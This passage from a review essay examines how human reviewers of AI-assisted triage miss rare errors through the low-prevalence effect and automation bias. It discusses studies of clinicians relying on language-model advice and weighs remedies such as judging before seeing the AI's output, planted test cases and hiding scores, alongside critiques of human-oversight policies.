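Caruso and colleagues found that when targets became rare, the response criterion (c) rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while sensitivity (d′) showed no reliable change. Radiologists and airport screeners were no less affected than novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a possible sign that journals favour striking results. The researchers lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

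Evidence from real screening also suggests that readers miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish study, radiologists read a set of past mammograms in which cancer was common. The original readers, who saw the mammograms in routine screening, where cancer is rare, had markedly lower sensitivity and markedly higher specificity. Loss of attention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

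When a triage system makes fewer mistakes, reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of them. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 cases that software has labelled low-risk. With very poor software, 500 of the cases need action and reviewers miss 10% of those, or 50. With much better software, only 20 need action, but reviewers miss 40% of those, or eight. Both miss rates are within the range that Caruso and colleagues cite from earlier experiments. The better software is still worth having because reviewers miss far fewer cases overall. But a manager who had tested the reviewers on a set where half the cases needed action would expect them to miss 10% of the 20, or only two.

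### When people and software do better together

Organisations often assume that a person with software will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption on 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The paper used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

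People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was better:

- When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46.
- When the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When the same experiment had them classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

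Combinations of people and AI did worse on decisions between fixed options than on open-ended work such as writing. Triage is a decision between fixed options. People made the final choice in more than 95% of the systems, and only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results as of 26 October 2026, from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, but this analysis was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could explain the association. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked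 only 30 by hand at each stage.

These comparisons may make human review look worse than it is in practice, for two reasons. The standard is the higher of two measured scores, which may be higher partly by chance. More importantly, an average score usually doesn't reflect information that only the person has, such as the allegation that an Allegheny call screener heard. The results are still a good reason to doubt that a final human decision will improve accuracy when the software is clearly better at the task and the person has no extra information.

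### Fluent advice from language models

A language model can give reasons and cite sources, which may help a reviewer notice the model's mistakes or may make those mistakes more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the model's answer and could then change their own.

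The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 736 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Of these, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more inclined to see the sources as supportive, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The result is still worrying for banks, where a model's note on an alert may cite real transactions in support of a wrong conclusion.

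*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a model now several generations old.

| Advice | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
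|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first diagnosis | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning did best, but it also came with the most accurate advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They point out that this removes many of the cases where advice could have made a difference. The last column has a similar weakness, because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistake alone. Radiologists followed the diagnosis about as often whether or not the explanation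 was correct, which suggests they did not check the explanation very closely.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) is one of the studies closest to ordinary case processing. Doctors worked from written hospital admission records, and lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When a model's answers were biased, most of the benefit disappeared, and having the model reason further did not restore it.

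People may also fail to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, reports that in an earlier randomised trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Efforts to reduce over-reliance can therefore make this under-use worse.

### Making people judge first

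The simplest remedy is to show the software's output only after the reviewer has formed a view. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. People who searched the image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks immediately, and raised no more false alarms. In another version, people could choose to see the marks but seldom did. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) also concludes from earlier work that wrong marks do more harm when they appear at the start.

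Having people answer before they see the model's answer does not fully prevent over-reliance. The physicians in Chanda's study did this for every question, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong.

Requiring reviewers to assess a case before they see the AI's result takes longer. In the Swedish screening study, AI support reduced the mean time for two radiologists to read an examination from 21 seconds to 13, while sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. A clinic that required a full reading before showing the AI's result would probably lose most of the time saved. The loss could be larger for case files, since a bank that uses software to shorten a ten-minute review saves little time if the analyst must first do the full review.

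Other designs force people to stop and think. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. An employer that introduced such a design would have to keep it in place despite complaints, and staff might learn to click through it.

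### Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly changed how well people performed with AI. The 2026 update found that explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone (p = 0.002), but did not report that they helped people with AI outperform the better of people alone or AI alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, adds that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

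After the mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). This may help if the probability is low when the software is wrong. In one example from the British study, the software marked three areas of a healthy breast image with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of ten readers wrongly marked the image without AI, and two did so with it. But if the patient had had cancer, the same low scores could have led readers to dismiss it.

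Wording matters too. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced marks on the image with a message beside it and found that changing the message affected how well people detected rare cancers. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) found a benefit from presenting the software as fallible. A warning is easy to add, so it is worth including, but people may stop noticing one that appears on every case.

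### Planted cases

Airport scanners in many countries use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

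In one experiment, 102 students did 250 searches for a T among Ls, and the T was present in 10% of them. Adding 50 searches with a planted T helped the students find more of the real ones, with hardly any more false alarms. In a later experiment, which used eye-tracking and two possible targets, planted targets raised the share of real targets that people found from 68.0% to 75.6%. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, rather than from telling people how they did.

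The benefit was limited to targets like the planted ones. When students looked for both a T and an O but the researchers planted only one of them, detection of the other did not improve. This is a serious limitation for drug safety, because a company could plant reports of hidden hospital stays and make its staff better at finding those without helping them to recognise a reaction like practolol's that nobody had seen before. CIOMS suggests planted errors for training, and these results are a reason to vary them as much as possible.

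Adding 50 planted cases to 250 real ones increases the reading by a fifth. A smaller share would mean less extra reading but might be less effective. The planted cases must be realistic, or staff will learn to recognise them, and someone must remove them before they reach a regulator.

### Second readers and other search methods

Adding a second reviewer doubles the work, and Becker and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether doing so reduces the low prevalence effect. If two reviewers each miss 40% of rare cases and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16% of those cases. But if both see the same "low-risk" label, or both overlook details at the end of long files, their mistakes will overlap more and the gain will be smaller. Hiding the label and the first reviewer's conclusion from the second reviewer would make their mistakes more independent.

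Several other ideas have failed. Showing people which parts of the screen they had not looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Video-recording people improved detection overall but did not reduce the low prevalence effect. In one set of seven remedies, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms.

A more surprising method is to change the question. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, adults had to pick the item most similar to the target on every screen, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the effect, but it returned when other researchers added a second step that asked whether the selected item really was a target. The method could still suit an audit. A bank could have an analyst choose the five most suspicious of 100 closed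 alerts, rather than judge each one separately, and send all five to an investigator with no further decision in between.

### Hiding the score

Hiding the software's output eliminates over-reliance, but also any benefit from the software. If Chanda's physicians had never seen the model's answers, they would have avoided 23 harmful changes but lost 110 corrections, so hiding the answers would have been a mistake for that model and those questions. The Colorado child welfare trial also found better results when teams had access to the score.

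The balance changes when the software misses a type of case that people would find without it, as with the 14 cancers in the British study. An organisation that is unsure could hide the label on one in twenty cases, chosen at random. This would show how much the label influences reviewers, who would still have its help on the other cases.

### Green's objection and the moral crumple zone

Some critics think these remedies address the wrong problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He argues that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight therefore makes things worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, then blame that person for the ones that get through.

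Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on operators and pilots who had received confusing information from automated systems.

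The safety physician who signs off "syncope, recovered" without having seen the hospital stay is in a similar position.

Human oversight seems to have worked in Allegheny and Colorado, which weakens the claim that people generally can't oversee algorithms. But these cases also support Green's demand for evidence, because nobody could have known the results without studying those workplaces.

Another reply is that reviewers do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as treating the affected person with dignity and making the decision easier to justify. A bank employee who is poor at spotting the software's mistakes can still listen to a customer before closing an account. This reply does not apply to alerts that customers never hear about.

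The law also limits how far an organisation can shift the blame, because drug companies and banks are legally responsible for missed reports no matter who signed the file. But an employer can still discipline an analyst for a mistake that its software made hard to avoid, so Elish's concern still applies most strongly to junior staff.

Green's proposal seems right that an organisation relying on reviewers to catch its software's mistakes should test whether they can do so before it adopts the software. A test with planted errors would take weeks, and the software may then sort cases for years.

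### From images to case files

Both effects probably occur in casework too, but their size is uncertain. A radiologist can see the whole image, while an analyst may have to open several systems to check one statement. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Automation bias could therefore be stronger in casework than in radiology, unless reviewers have their own information, as the call screeners did.

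The low prevalence effect may carry over less well to case review. Some misses in simple searches are slips of the finger that people correct when given the chance, and an analyst who spends ten minutes on a file is unlikely to close it by reflex. The difference in feedback may matter even more, because Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after each search whether they had been right, and case reviewers seldom learn this.

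Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In experiments where people sorted items one at a time into categories, they began to count more doubtful items as targets when clear ones became rare. A reviewer who sees few serious reports might also start to treat milder ones as serious. This would add work, but the reviewer would miss fewer cases. It is not known which effect is stronger in casework, so the assumption that reviewers will overlook more cases in a low-risk pile is uncertain.

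The rates of targets and errors in the experiments also differ from those in practice. Most studies of rare targets used rates of 2% to 5%, whereas in the invented filter example, one in 785 cases in the low-risk pile needed action. The studies of wrong advice included far more errors than a good product would make. The language model experiments used weaker models than those of 2026, and tested them on exam questions and short case descriptions, which averaged 55 words in Spitzer's study. Current models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, so their mistakes may be harder for a reviewer to notice.

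Organisations could reduce this uncertainty with experiments on their own files. A drug company could take 200 past reports with known outcomes and randomly assign safety staff to see them with the right seriousness label, a wrong one or none. Large randomised trials with professionals who review documents are feasible. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers at a machine-learning conference to a permissive or a conservative policy on using language models, and compared reviews of the same papers. That trial tested policies on using AI, not responses to planted errors. A drug company or a bank would need both random assignment and planted errors to learn how many of its software's mistakes its reviewers catch.
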